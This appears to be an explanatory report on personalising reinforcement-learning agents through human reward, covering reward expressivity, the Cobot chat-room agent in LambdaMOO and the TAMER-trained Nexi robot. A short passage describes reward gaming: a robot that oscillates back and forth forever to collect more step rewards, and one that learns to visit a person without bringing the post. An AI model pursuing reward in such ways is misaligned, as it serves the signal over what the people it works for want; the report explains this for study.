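# Personalising AI or robot behaviour by changing only the reward signal

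## What changes and what stays fixed when only the reward differs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as a point for each game won, but a person watching the agent can also give it with a button, a word or a smile. Researchers call this human reward, and the person who gives it the trainer. Because people approve of different things, human reward might be a simple way to personalise an agent. Each owner would reward a copy of the same learning program, and each copy would learn different behaviour. Researchers have tried this since 2000, first with an agent in a chat room, then with robots, and more recently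 with language models.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe teaching a wheeled robot named Nexi several ways of moving in relation to an object. They wrote that a trainer can teach different behaviours "by changing only the reward provided to the agent", but added in parentheses that the trainer's interaction with the robot's environment had changed as well. Nexi chose its actions according to where the object was, and the trainer could move the object, so a trainer teaching a different behaviour could put the robot in different situations. The robot's experience would then differ in more than the reward.

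### The parts of a learning problem

A state is the agent's situation as its sensors and software represent it. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it is what people usually mean by the agent's behaviour.

The reward signal is the stream of numbers the agent receives. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each state and action. With human trainers, the signal can differ between trainers even when the rule built into the equipment is the same. Nexi's trainer, for example, held a remote control with one button that sent +1 and another that sent −1. Two people using that remote would send different signals if they pressed the buttons at different moments.

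Most agents maximise a weighted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic.

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) defines a learning problem by six items: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, the reward function, the discount factor, and the states the agent may start in. Changing only the reward, taken literally, means keeping the other five the same. The possible states depend on the features the software builds them from, so a camera that recognises faces gives a robot different states from a camera that does not.

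The learning algorithm must also stay the same, along with the policy it starts from and its settings, such as how fast it revises its estimates, how often it tries random actions, and how it matches a late button press to an earlier action. This is because, as Sorg (2011) explains in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, two reward functions that encode the same preferences in theory may produce different behaviour depending on the agent that learns from them. If two users have different algorithms as well as different rewards, nobody can tell which of the two made their robots behave differently.

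When a person gives the reward, the environment is the hardest thing to keep fixed, because that person is usually part of it. Someone who wants a robot to keep its distance may also walk differently around it. A strict test would require the trainer to influence the robot only through the reward, or at least a record of what else the trainer did.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Reward can personalise behaviour" may mean that one learner can acquire several behaviours, that it can acquire different behaviours for different people, or that those people are better off as a result. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

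One experimenter with several reward functions can show that a single learner can acquire several behaviours. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Training involved no particular task, though it used recordings of human motion and penalties for unsafe movement. The model learned to summarise states as vectors, and it learned a policy that takes one further vector as an input. To give the robot a task, an engineer writes a reward function. The software applies it to a sample of states stored from training, multiplies each state's vector by its reward, and averages the results. The policy takes this average as its further input, and the robot acts with no more training. A reward based on pelvis height made the robot sit or crouch, one based on velocity made it walk, and one based on wrist height made it raise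 its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up.

That is about as close to changing only the reward as a physical robot allows, although the model had already learned its repertoire and the reward only selected from it. But when Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for a single arm-raising reward with different samples of stored states, the robot raised its arms in visibly different ways. A difference between two policies is therefore evidence of the reward's effect only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs with the same reward.

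This check matters more when the claim is about people. To support such a claim, an experiment needs several trainers, each rewarding the same learner towards their own goal, and the resulting policies must differ more between trainers than between sessions with the same trainer. The Nexi study cannot provide this evidence because its first author did all the training, and *BFM-Zero* cannot because engineers wrote every reward.

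A rising reward does not prove that users are better served, because people may press the button more generously as they get used to a robot. Proving that takes evidence from outside the reward signal. For example, each user could compare the policy trained on their own reward with one trained on a stranger's, without knowing which is which. Such evidence is scarcer than one might expect. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have given less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy than to how agents learn from it.

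### A robot with two states

Suppose a household robot distinguishes two states, person far and person near, and has two actions, approach and stay. If it approaches, the person is near at the next step. If it stays, the person is far, because people wander around the house. Ines and Omar each have a copy of this robot. Ines likes hers to come over and then stop, while Omar likes his to keep still. They reward their robots as follows.

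| State | Action | Reward from Ines | Reward from Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person far | Approach | 1 | 0 |
| Person far | Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Person near | Approach | 0 | 0 |
| Person near | Stay | 1 | 1 |

In each state, a myopic agent takes the action with the higher reward, so Ines's robot approaches when she is far and stays when she is near, and Omar's robot always stays.

With γ = 0.9, the agent must also count future rewards. Taking the rewarded action at every step earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking the unrewarded action once and the rewarded one ever after earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These totals are the same in both states and for both users, so each user's policy does not change. The two robots share their states, actions, starting point and algorithm, but they behave differently whenever the person is far.

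Suppose Ines stops judging actions and instead gives 1 whenever the robot is near her and 0 whenever it is far, whatever it is doing. At γ = 0.9, the robot learns to approach in both states. When she is near, approaching is worth 10 and staying 9.1; when she is far, approaching is worth 9 and staying 8.1. At γ = 0, the two actions tie in each state because they earn the same immediate reward, so the robot has no basis for choosing. The discount factor should therefore also be held fixed, since changing it can change what the robot learns from the same reward. Knox and Stone make the general point that the reward given to a myopic agent can encode a policy, but not the broader goal that the policy serves. The trainer has to micromanage, judging each action in each kind of situation.

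### Why reward can pick out any deterministic policy

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Two states with two actions each allow four such policies, and ten states with four actions each allow more than a million. The method used for Ines and Omar works for every one of these policies.

For any deterministic policy, there is a reward function that makes it the only optimal policy in every state. One such function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible. An agent that departs from it in some state receives 0 for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so its total from that state is at least 1 lower. This argument doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so it holds in any environment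 with these states and actions.

This reward assumes that the interaction goes on indefinitely. If the session ends when the agent reaches some state, an agent that delays the ending may collect more rewards of 1 than an agent that behaves as intended. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) avoids this by giving 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. The intended policy then totals 0, and an agent can't get a higher total by delaying the ending.

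Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, judge policies by the reward they earn from the starting state. By that measure, no reward can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This hardly matters for personalisation, since no user would see the difference.

The limits set by what the agent can sense and do matter much more. Suppose Ines wants company by day and solitude in the evening, and rewards the robot accordingly, but the robot has no clock. It then treats day and evening as the same state, "person far". If two thirds of these occasions fall in the daytime, approaching earns 2/3 on average and staying earns 1/3, so a myopic robot approaches every time and is wrong every evening. No pattern of button presses can fix this. An engineer could add a clock, which would turn two states into four and four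 policies into sixteen, but then more than the reward would have changed. Missing actions set the same kind of limit. A robot that can only approach or stay will never learn to back away, however strongly Omar would approve.

Something similar happens if Ines and Omar share one robot that cannot tell them apart. When the person is far and equally likely to be Ines or Omar, approaching and staying both earn an average reward of 1/2, because the users' opposing preferences cancel out. To personalise its behaviour, the robot needs either a separate learner for each user or a state that identifies the user.

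Abel and colleagues illustrate the gap with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who must learn it from reward. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent. The argument above covers only the part of this gap that remains once Bob's states and actions are given. It also covers only deterministic policies, and some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function over states and actions.

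The result is also weaker than it sounds. Skalse and Abate call the question of whether a reward can express a task "rather trivial" if the task is defined only by a single best policy, since a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy. They mostly use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the order the task specifies, because an agent in a complex environment often cannot find the best policy and the ranking of imperfect ones then matters. A reward of 1 or 0 penalises every mistake equally. Omar might barely notice a robot that sets off towards him from across the room and be furious with one that crowds him at his desk, but under his rewards in the table the robot loses one point in either case. If the robot will make some mistakes, the rewards should reflect which ones he minds more. The argument also leaves open whether a real person would give the required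 rewards consistently and in every state.

### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

Knox and Stone distinguish the reward from the user's wishes, which this report has so far treated as equivalent. The learning objective is the quantity the agent maximises, such as the discounted sum of human reward. The task objective is what the trainer wants the agent to do, which the agent cannot access directly. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task objective.

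Their example is a trainer who wants a robot to come to her and rewards only the actions that serve this aim. Suppose she stands three steps away, each step towards her earns 1, the session ends when the robot arrives, and γ = 1, so that later rewards count in full. Walking straight to her earns 3. Stepping back earns 0, but the next step forward earns another 1, so a robot that moves back and forth forever earns more than any robot that arrives. If the learning objective is changed to γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts, the same rewards make the robot walk straight to her.

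Sorg separates the reward a designer uses to evaluate an agent from the reward that guides it, and argues that if the agent has limited ability to plan or learn, the guiding reward should not simply copy the designer's wishes as closely as possible. For example, a designer who cares only about winning at chess may do better to reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen, because wins are too rare for the program to learn much from them.

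Such help can also lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a simple case in which a reward function slightly confuses what a person wants for its own sake with what the person wants as a means to it. An agent that maximised this reward performed poorly by the person's true goals. Human trainers can easily give such rewards. If Ines presses the button each time the robot comes over because it usually brings her the post, she is rewarding the visit as well as the delivery, and the robot may learn to visit her without any post.

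## One chat-room agent rewarded by 254 people, 2000 to 2006

For five months in 2000, 254 users of an online chat community rewarded and punished a program called Cobot, which learned a separate policy from each of them. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits it as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment given by people. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) report the same five months of training, the second in more detail.

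### A regular in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world laid out as a mansion. Pavel Curtis founded it at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Users move from room to room, talk to whoever is there, and type verbs to act. If someone types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that this person comforts Buster. Users can also write their own verbs. In 2000 the community had 4,836 active accounts, and many of its members had known one another for years.

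Cobot logged in like any other user in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It counted who did what to whom, and on request it told users whom they interacted with most or who behaved like them. It could also chat crudely by picking sentences from long documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto. After Cobot began offering its statistics, the share of events in the room directed at it rose from about 3 in every 1,000 to more than 50. This popularity mattered because its later training depended on users being willing to respond to it.

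The researchers then wanted Cobot to speak without being spoken to. They let the users train it because they doubted that anyone could write rules for when a remark would be welcome in such a place, and they expected any rules to become outdated as tastes changed.

### Nine actions and two kinds of reward

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), or introduce two users it had never seen interact. It could raise a topic in four ways, by saying it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. The last two actions each started a roll call, a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot built one kind of roll call around a noun from the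 recent conversation and the other around a verb phrase.

Users trained Cobot with two new verbs, *reward* and *punish*, which sent it a positive or a negative number. Anyone could use them at any time. The researchers also counted some existing verbs that expressed approval or disapproval, such as *hug* and *spank*, but gave them less weight. Any feedback that arrived before Cobot's next action counted towards its latest one, and the algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions.

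This made training easy but noisy. Cobot's older functions kept running throughout, and users had been hugging it long before hugs counted as rewards. Someone who hugged Cobot for a witty reply would unknowingly reward whichever of the nine actions it had taken last. A single action could also produce very different remarks, so a user who punished one dull quotation about a senator made every quotation from the politics section less likely.

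### Why each user had a separate learner

Unlike the robot that Ines and Omar shared, Cobot could tell its users apart, because everyone in LambdaMOO logs in under a name. Its designers had three reasons for training a separate learner for each user, although they could have trained one learner on everybody's feedback, with the names of those present as part of the state.

One reason was that the researchers already knew that who was in the room mattered more than, say, how busy it was, whereas a single learner would have had to discover this from experience. Another was the shortage of data. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. A learner that recorded the presence or absence of 250 people would face 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations, nearly all of which would never occur. Finally, the researchers expected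 a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want the enthusiasts' tastes to decide what everyone else heard. This expectation proved correct, with one person, whom they call User M, responding to 594 of the 3,171 actions that drew any feedback, or 19 per cent.

Each user's feedback trained only that user's policy, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes Cobot as a system in which multiple users "work together to create the reward function". If they had, Cobot would provide evidence about compromise but little about personalisation.

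Each learner also had its own version of the state. It included how active the user was, how often others addressed the user, and how many of the people present were the user's regular companions. It also included the recent use of groups of verbs such as *grin* and *smile*, the pace of events, the room Cobot was in, and whether anyone had held a roll call lately. Another feature, called the bias, always equalled 1 and captured what the user liked regardless of the situation.

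For every feature, the learner stored nine weights, one for each action. When the feature was present, a positive weight made the action more likely and a negative weight made it less likely. All weights started at zero, so every user's policy initially gave each action the same probability, about 0.11. The algorithm was a policy-gradient method: it adjusted the policy's weights directly, in the direction that, judging by the feedback, would bring more reward. If a user rewards roll calls but punishes them when someone else has just held one, the weight linking the bias to roll calls rises and the weight linking other people's recent roll calls to the same action falls. Cobot then learns to start roll calls for this user only when nobody else has done so recently.

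### Mixing the policies of the people in the room

Cobot spoke to the whole room, so it acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present. In a simplified version of this mixture, every user has equal weight. With two users present, if one's policy gives a certain roll call a probability of 0.9 and the other's gives it 0.1, Cobot would start that roll call with probability 0.5. If the first user left, the probability would drop to 0.1.

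If the first user is in a room with nine people whose policies are still uniform, the probability becomes (0.9 + 9 × 1/9)/10 = 0.19, not far above the 0.11 that Cobot started with. The average includes people who have taught Cobot nothing, which dilutes the first user's preferences.

The Cobot papers refer to a method by Christian Shelton, one of Cobot's builders, for the actual rule. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* starts from the fact that people's rewards share no common unit. Suppose one user gives 2 for a roll call and nothing for a comment on the room, while another gives nothing for the roll call and 3 for the comment. If the agent adds these up, the comment wins by 3 to 2. If the first user doubles every reward, the roll call wins by 4 to 3, although nobody's preferences have changed.

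Shelton's remedy was to limit each person's influence. Everyone present has one unit of effort to divide among the possible situations, and in each situation has a vote, which is a set of probabilities over the actions. The policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of action a in situation x, αₛ(x) is the effort that user s puts into that situation, and vₛ(x, a) is that user's vote for the action. A user who puts a lot of effort into one situation has less left for the others.

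A person's vote depends on who else is voting, so a stored vote can stop reflecting what they want when someone joins or leaves. For example, if one person wants action A every time and another wants an even mix of A and B, the second person must vote entirely for B to get that mix. If the first person then leaves, the stored vote makes the agent choose B every time instead of the even mix the second person wants. Shelton's algorithm therefore stores an estimate of each person's preferences and recalculates the votes whenever someone joins or leaves. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no person could do better by changing only their own.

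Shelton also tested the method in a simulation that shows the problem with simple averaging. An agent stands where two loops meet. One person rewards it for passing through a door on the left loop, the other for passing through a door on the right loop. Averaging the two people's ideal policies makes the agent choose left or right at random at every step on the way to the doors, so it wanders near the middle and seldom reaches either. Adding their rewards makes it circle one loop forever. Under Shelton's method, both people put most of their effort into the junction, where they disagree. The agent picks a loop at random there and then goes round it quickly.

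It is unclear how much of this ran inside Cobot. Shelton's published algorithm estimates preferences by least squares and assumes that everyone shares the same observations, whereas the Cobot papers describe a policy-gradient learner and separate features for each user. Shelton reports only simulations. A plain average would probably have caused less harm in the Living Room than in the corridor, because starting a roll call does little to stop Cobot from commenting on the room a few minutes later.

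Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, address the same problem of incomparable rewards. They reject summing for the same reason as Shelton, and use voting rules instead. They score a policy for each person by the fraction of all possible policies that the person would like less. Doubling someone's rewards leaves that fraction unchanged. Under one of their rules, an adaptation of the Borda count, the policy with the highest total of these fractions wins. However, they seek a single collective policy for a fixed group, while Cobot's audience changed from minute to minute.

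### What five months of feedback taught

The researchers tuned the algorithm in a private room with a few friendly users, then released the learning version in the Living Room on 10 May 2000. By 10 October the agent had taken 63,123 actions on its own initiative, about one every three and a half minutes. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of these (5 per cent). Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more.

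For the great majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to uniform. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most users gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and may not have had one. Learning was clearest for User M and a second user, S.

| | User M | User S | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions rewarded or punished | 594 | 69 | – |
| Total reward, ignoring plus and minus signs | 607.63 | 105.93 | – |
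| Probability of a roll call (two actions) | 0.99 | not reported | 0.22 |
| Probability of commenting on the room | at most 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is the negative of the sum of each action's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action and ln 9, or about 2.2, for one that chooses evenly among nine actions. Raising e to the entropy gives something like the number of actions in regular use, which is 9 for the uniform policy, 6.9 for S and 1.03 for M.

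M's policy must have chosen the same kind of roll call almost every time, because dividing its 0.99 evenly between the two kinds would have given an entropy of about 0.7 or higher. S's policy had an entropy of 1.93, close to the maximum of 1.95 for a policy that gives one action 0.38. The other eight actions therefore had nearly equal probabilities, which means that Cobot had learned hardly anything about S's tastes beyond that one action.

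To check the learning, the researchers ranked the nine actions for M in three ways: by the average reward M gave, by the policy Cobot learned for M, and by how much more often Cobot took each action when M was present than overall. The three rankings agreed almost perfectly. The rankings for S also agreed closely, though the pattern was harder to see. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour moved towards that user's preferences, and when the user left, its behaviour became more uniform again.

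This is good evidence that the system worked as designed, but weaker evidence that the policies captured lasting preferences, since a learner that makes rewarded actions more likely will tend to match its rewards even if a user gives them at random. Chance is not a plausible explanation for M's result, because M gave 594 responses and had one overwhelming favourite. S responded to only 69 actions, an average of fewer than eight for each of the nine types, so a preference of 0.38 could result from S being in a good mood a few times. The shift when a user arrived follows partly from the mixing rule, which includes a user's policy whenever that user is present. Still, it shows that one person's training could change what everyone in the room heard.

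### Preferences that depended on the company

M wanted roll calls whatever was going on. A few other users seemed to want different things in different situations, and the researchers looked for these users by comparing weights. The nine bias weights describe a user's general preferences, and the nine weights of any other feature describe how that feature changes them. If the two sets point in the same direction, the feature only strengthens the user's usual preferences. The wider the angle between them, the more the feature alters which actions the user favours. The researchers ignored features with very small weights, because every weight had started at zero.

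For User O, the features that recorded recent or repeated roll calls were at 40 degrees to the bias, and O seemed to dislike roll calls most when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User C's preferences also changed when other people were holding roll calls (34 degrees). User B's changed slightly (10 degrees) around people who often addressed B, and Isbell and colleagues speculate that B ignored Cobot when surrounded by friends. User P followed Cobot to its home, a separate room where it was usually alone, and trained it there. The feature for that room was at 22 degrees to P's bias.

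These readings are plausible but much less secure than the result for M. The researchers give no margin of error for the angles, and support their interpretations with their own impressions of the users. For part of the group, the weights were all small, so the researchers had to lower the minimum size they counted.

### What differed besides the reward

Cobot comes fairly close to changing only the reward. Every user's learner had the same nine actions, the same kind of algorithm and the same uniform starting policy, but the states differed because each learner tracked its own user's activity and companions. For O, B, C and P, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between two policies came from what the users rewarded and how much from the situations their learners recorded. This matters less for M and S, whose policies were nearly independent of the state. Differences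 in the state features can hardly explain why one policy favoured roll calls and the other favoured comments on the room.

The users' experience of Cobot also differed. M could reward only what Cobot did while M was there, which depended on the policies of everyone else in the room. User P chose where to train Cobot, much as Nexi's trainer chose where to put the object. Cobot acted more often at home than in the Living Room. Users could also control Cobot without using rewards. For example, one verb stopped it from speaking aloud for a random length of time, and certain regulars could tell it to ignore a particular person.

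The researchers do not report whether two policies trained on separate halves of M's feedback would have resembled each other more than either resembled S's policy. They also did not run a version of Cobot with a single shared learner, so nobody knows whether users would have liked it less. In *Cobot*, a shorter paper on the same data, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues write that replicating such an experiment, on a community of people scattered around the world, is virtually impossible.

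### Why reward fell while Cobot learned

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas a reinforcement learner's average reward should normally rise as it improves. The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, for M and S as well as for users as a whole. The drop in average reward was therefore not simply a matter of users switching from rewards to punishments.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that tastes drifted. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and many objects there had delighted people at first and annoyed them later. With such users, the reward function changes while the learner is fitting it. The second is that users who were getting what they wanted saw no reason to keep saying so. Unlike a programmed reward function, a person may stop rewarding good behaviour once it becomes normal and let the odd mistake pass.

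The second effect can hide successful learning. Suppose a user likes only roll calls. At first, 20 of every 100 actions are roll calls, and the user rewards half of them with 1 point each, so the average reward is 0.10 per action. Later, 60 of every 100 actions are roll calls, but the user rewards only one in fifteen of them. The average drops to 0.04, although Cobot is doing what the user likes three times as often.

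For this reason Isbell and colleagues judged Cobot by whether its policies matched the users' rewards, not by how much reward it collected. They cite M and S as strong evidence for the second explanation, since both gave less feedback even as Cobot learned what they liked. That seems too strong, because M's policy had settled almost entirely on one kind of roll call in a community that prized novelty, and M may simply have become bored. Later experiments found other reasons why feedback tapers off. The researchers could have asked M and S why they gave less feedback, but they report no survey or interviews about the training.

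## Five behaviours taught to one robot by reward alone, 2009 to 2013

In 2013, W. Bradley Knox used feedback to teach the robot Nexi five different behaviours. He was Nexi's only trainer and gave it plenty of feedback, whereas most of Cobot's 254 trainers gave too little for it to learn what they liked. Nexi learned through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method Knox had developed with Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin.

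### How TAMER learns from a trainer

A chess program that is rewarded only when it wins a game has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit. This credit assignment problem is a large part of what makes reinforcement learning slow. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer removes most of it. Someone who sees a robot rolling towards a staircase presses the negative button immediately, having already considered the likely consequences. TAMER therefore treats human reward as a complete judgement of what the agent has just done and uses a discount factor of 0.

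The agent still has to work out which recent action the trainer meant, because people take a moment to react. TAMER models this delay as a probability distribution and gives each recent action a share of the reward equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses a button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

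These shares give TAMER a set of examples, each consisting of a state, an action and a label, which is the reward credited to that action. TAMER fits a model to the examples that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state, including states in which the trainer has never given a reward. This is supervised learning, like predicting house prices from past sales. The agent can keep using the model after the trainer has left. In the 2009 version, the model changed only when the trainer pressed a button, since silence might mean that the trainer had stopped watching or was satisfied. A trainer who fell silent because all was going well, as some of Cobot's users may have done, would therefore not undo any of the learning.

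The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted reward. It usually doesn't need to try actions at random, because the trainer can punish an unwanted action until its predicted reward falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This works less well if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists. The predictions can be quite inaccurate without harm, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

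Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen who trained agents on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. The best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Early games matter more for a robot, because every attempt takes real time and somebody has to watch it.

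One benefit Knox and Stone expected was that people without technical training could teach agents the policies they preferred, and they said their experiments tested this. But they told every trainer to aim for the highest possible score. The results are therefore good evidence that people can train a TAMER agent quickly, but hardly any evidence that they can train it to do different things.

### Nexi and the movable object

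Nexi is a wheeled humanoid robot built for research on how robots and people interact. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, had already used TAMER to teach it two simple behaviours, turning to face the trainer and keeping a set distance along a straight line. They gave the software only the angle to the trainer for the first behaviour and only the distance for the second, so the two differed in their states as well as their rewards. Knox and his colleagues also taught two opposite behaviours, following and avoiding the trainer, with the same features for both, but only in simulation.

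In the 2013 experiment, the physical robot, Nexi, used the same features and actions for every behaviour. The features were the distance in metres from Nexi to a movable object and the angle from Nexi's heading to the object. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects with infrared cameras, supplied the positions. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. At the speeds the researchers set, one action moved the robot forward by at most 11 centimetres or turned it by at most 21 degrees.

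Besides the buttons for +1 and −1, Knox's remote had an emergency stop and a button that switched learning on and off, so that he could watch what the robot had learned without changing it. The software assumed that he pressed a reward button between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the behaviour he was judging, with every delay in that range equally likely. If Knox pressed a button half a second after Nexi had switched from moving forward to turning, half the credit would go to the turn and half to the forward movement.

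### Predicting the reward for one action

Nexi's software predicted rewards with the nearest-neighbour method. To estimate the reward for moving forward, it looked up earlier times Nexi had moved forward in similar states and averaged their labels. It kept separate records for each action, so a reward for turning left did not affect the prediction for turning right.

The software averaged k occasions, where k was the square root of the number of samples for that action, rounded down. With 9 to 15 samples k is 3, and with 100 it is 10. As k grows, a single mistaken press matters less. To measure how similar two states were, the software rescaled both features so that the range observed in training ran from 0 to 1, then took the straight-line distance, d, between the two points.

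It also shrank each label towards zero according to that distance:

predicted reward = (1/k) Σᵢ hᵢ × max(1 − dᵢ/2, 1/(1 + 5dᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the label of neighbour i. Without this scaling, one early punishment for moving forward would count in full everywhere in the room, and Nexi might stop moving forward altogether. The first term in the brackets is larger up to a distance of 1.8. Two states within the observed range are never more than about 1.4 apart, so the second term matters only when the object is far outside that range.

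Suppose Nexi has three neighbours for moving forward, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, labelled +1, +1 and −1. The scaling factors are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, so the prediction is (0.95 + 0.9 − 0.8)/3 = 0.35. If the trainer has not yet rewarded or punished the other three actions, their predictions are 0, so Nexi moves forward.

A trainer with the opposite taste would have given labels of −1, −1 and +1. The prediction would then be −0.35, lower than the other actions, which tie at 0. The software breaks ties by repeating the previous action, so if Nexi was standing still, it would stay still. The robot behaves differently even though the states, actions and software are the same in both cases.

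In a live session, the two robots' experiences would soon differ as well, because the one that moves forward would collect samples closer to the object than the other. This difference would still come from the reward, because the reward caused the movement.

### The five behaviours

Knox taught each of these behaviours separately:

- **Go to.** Nexi turns to face the object, moves towards it and stops just in front of it.
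- **Keep conversational distance.** Nexi approaches the object but stops about two feet (60 centimetres) away, roughly as far apart as two people stand when they talk.
- **Look away.** Nexi turns until it has its back to the object. It never moves forward.
- **Toy tantrum.** Nexi stays still while the object is near its front, as if it had been given a toy. Otherwise it turns from side to side, as if demanding the toy back. It never moves forward.
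- **Magnetic control.** The object repels Nexi from behind, like one magnet pushing another. If the object is near the middle of its back, Nexi moves forward. If it is behind the left shoulder, Nexi turns right, and if it is behind the right shoulder, Nexi turns left. Otherwise it stays still.

All five behaviours depend only on where the object is. Toy tantrum needs only the object's angle, not a memory of the last turn, which Nexi's features did not include. If the robot turns right when the object is behind it to the left, and left when the object is behind it to the right, each turn can put the object on its other side, so that it then turns back.

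The table shows how long each successful session took. Active time counts only the minutes in which learning was switched on.

| Behaviour | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These are short times for a physical robot. In 4.7 minutes Nexi could take fewer than 200 actions, given how long each one lasted.

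### When the trainer and the robot registered different things

Some sessions failed. The University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* lists sessions in chronological order: a success with "go to", three failed attempts at "magnetic control", then successes with "conversational distance", "look away", "magnetic control" and "toy tantrum".

Knox and colleagues traced nearly all the failures to differences between what the trainer saw and what the software recorded. Most often, the object had left the area covered by the infrared cameras, and the software kept using its last known position without Knox noticing. If he had carried the object from Nexi's front to its back, for example, and then rewarded the robot for moving away, the software would have recorded a reward for driving forward with the object in front. The robot would have learned the wrong behaviour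 even though Knox's rewards were correct for what he saw.

To fix this, the researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, so the trainer knew when his presses would be misleading. They did not change the reward or the learning method. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

The timing of actions caused a similar problem. Nexi is heavy and takes a moment to speed up or slow down, so each new action became visible slightly after the software had registered it. A trainer reacting to what he saw could easily reward the wrong action. The researchers therefore made each action long enough for the trainer to see it and respond before it ended. Repeating the previous action when there was a tie also helped, because it reduced the number of switches.

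Simulations rarely have these problems, since the screen usually shows the state the software is using. With a physical robot, a designer might restrict the trainer's view to what the robot can sense. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and others in which some people steered a robot using only its own limited view, while others had a video feed. Those with the limited view performed worse, but the robot learned more from their examples.

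These failures affect personalisation too. Two users' robots may behave differently because the users wanted different things, or because one user kept carrying the object out of range. The reward records alone would not show which was the cause.

### How much of the difference came from the reward

"Go to" is the hardest behaviour to compare with the rest. It took about three times as long to teach as keeping a conversational distance, which requires nearly the same movements and differs mainly in where the robot stops. Knox taught "go to" before the alarm existed, on a day when he and his colleagues were still adjusting the implementation, including how long actions lasted and what they did. By the later sessions, he had half a day's more practice and a training strategy that seemed to work better. These changes probably explain most of the gap in training time.

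The other four behaviours make a cleaner comparison, and look away and toy tantrum are the most informative pair. Look away requires Nexi to turn when the object is in front of it and to stay still when the object is directly behind it. Toy tantrum requires the opposite. Neither behaviour involves moving forward. Knox taught both after adding the alarm, with the same features, actions and software, so their opposite responses are hard to explain without the different rewards.

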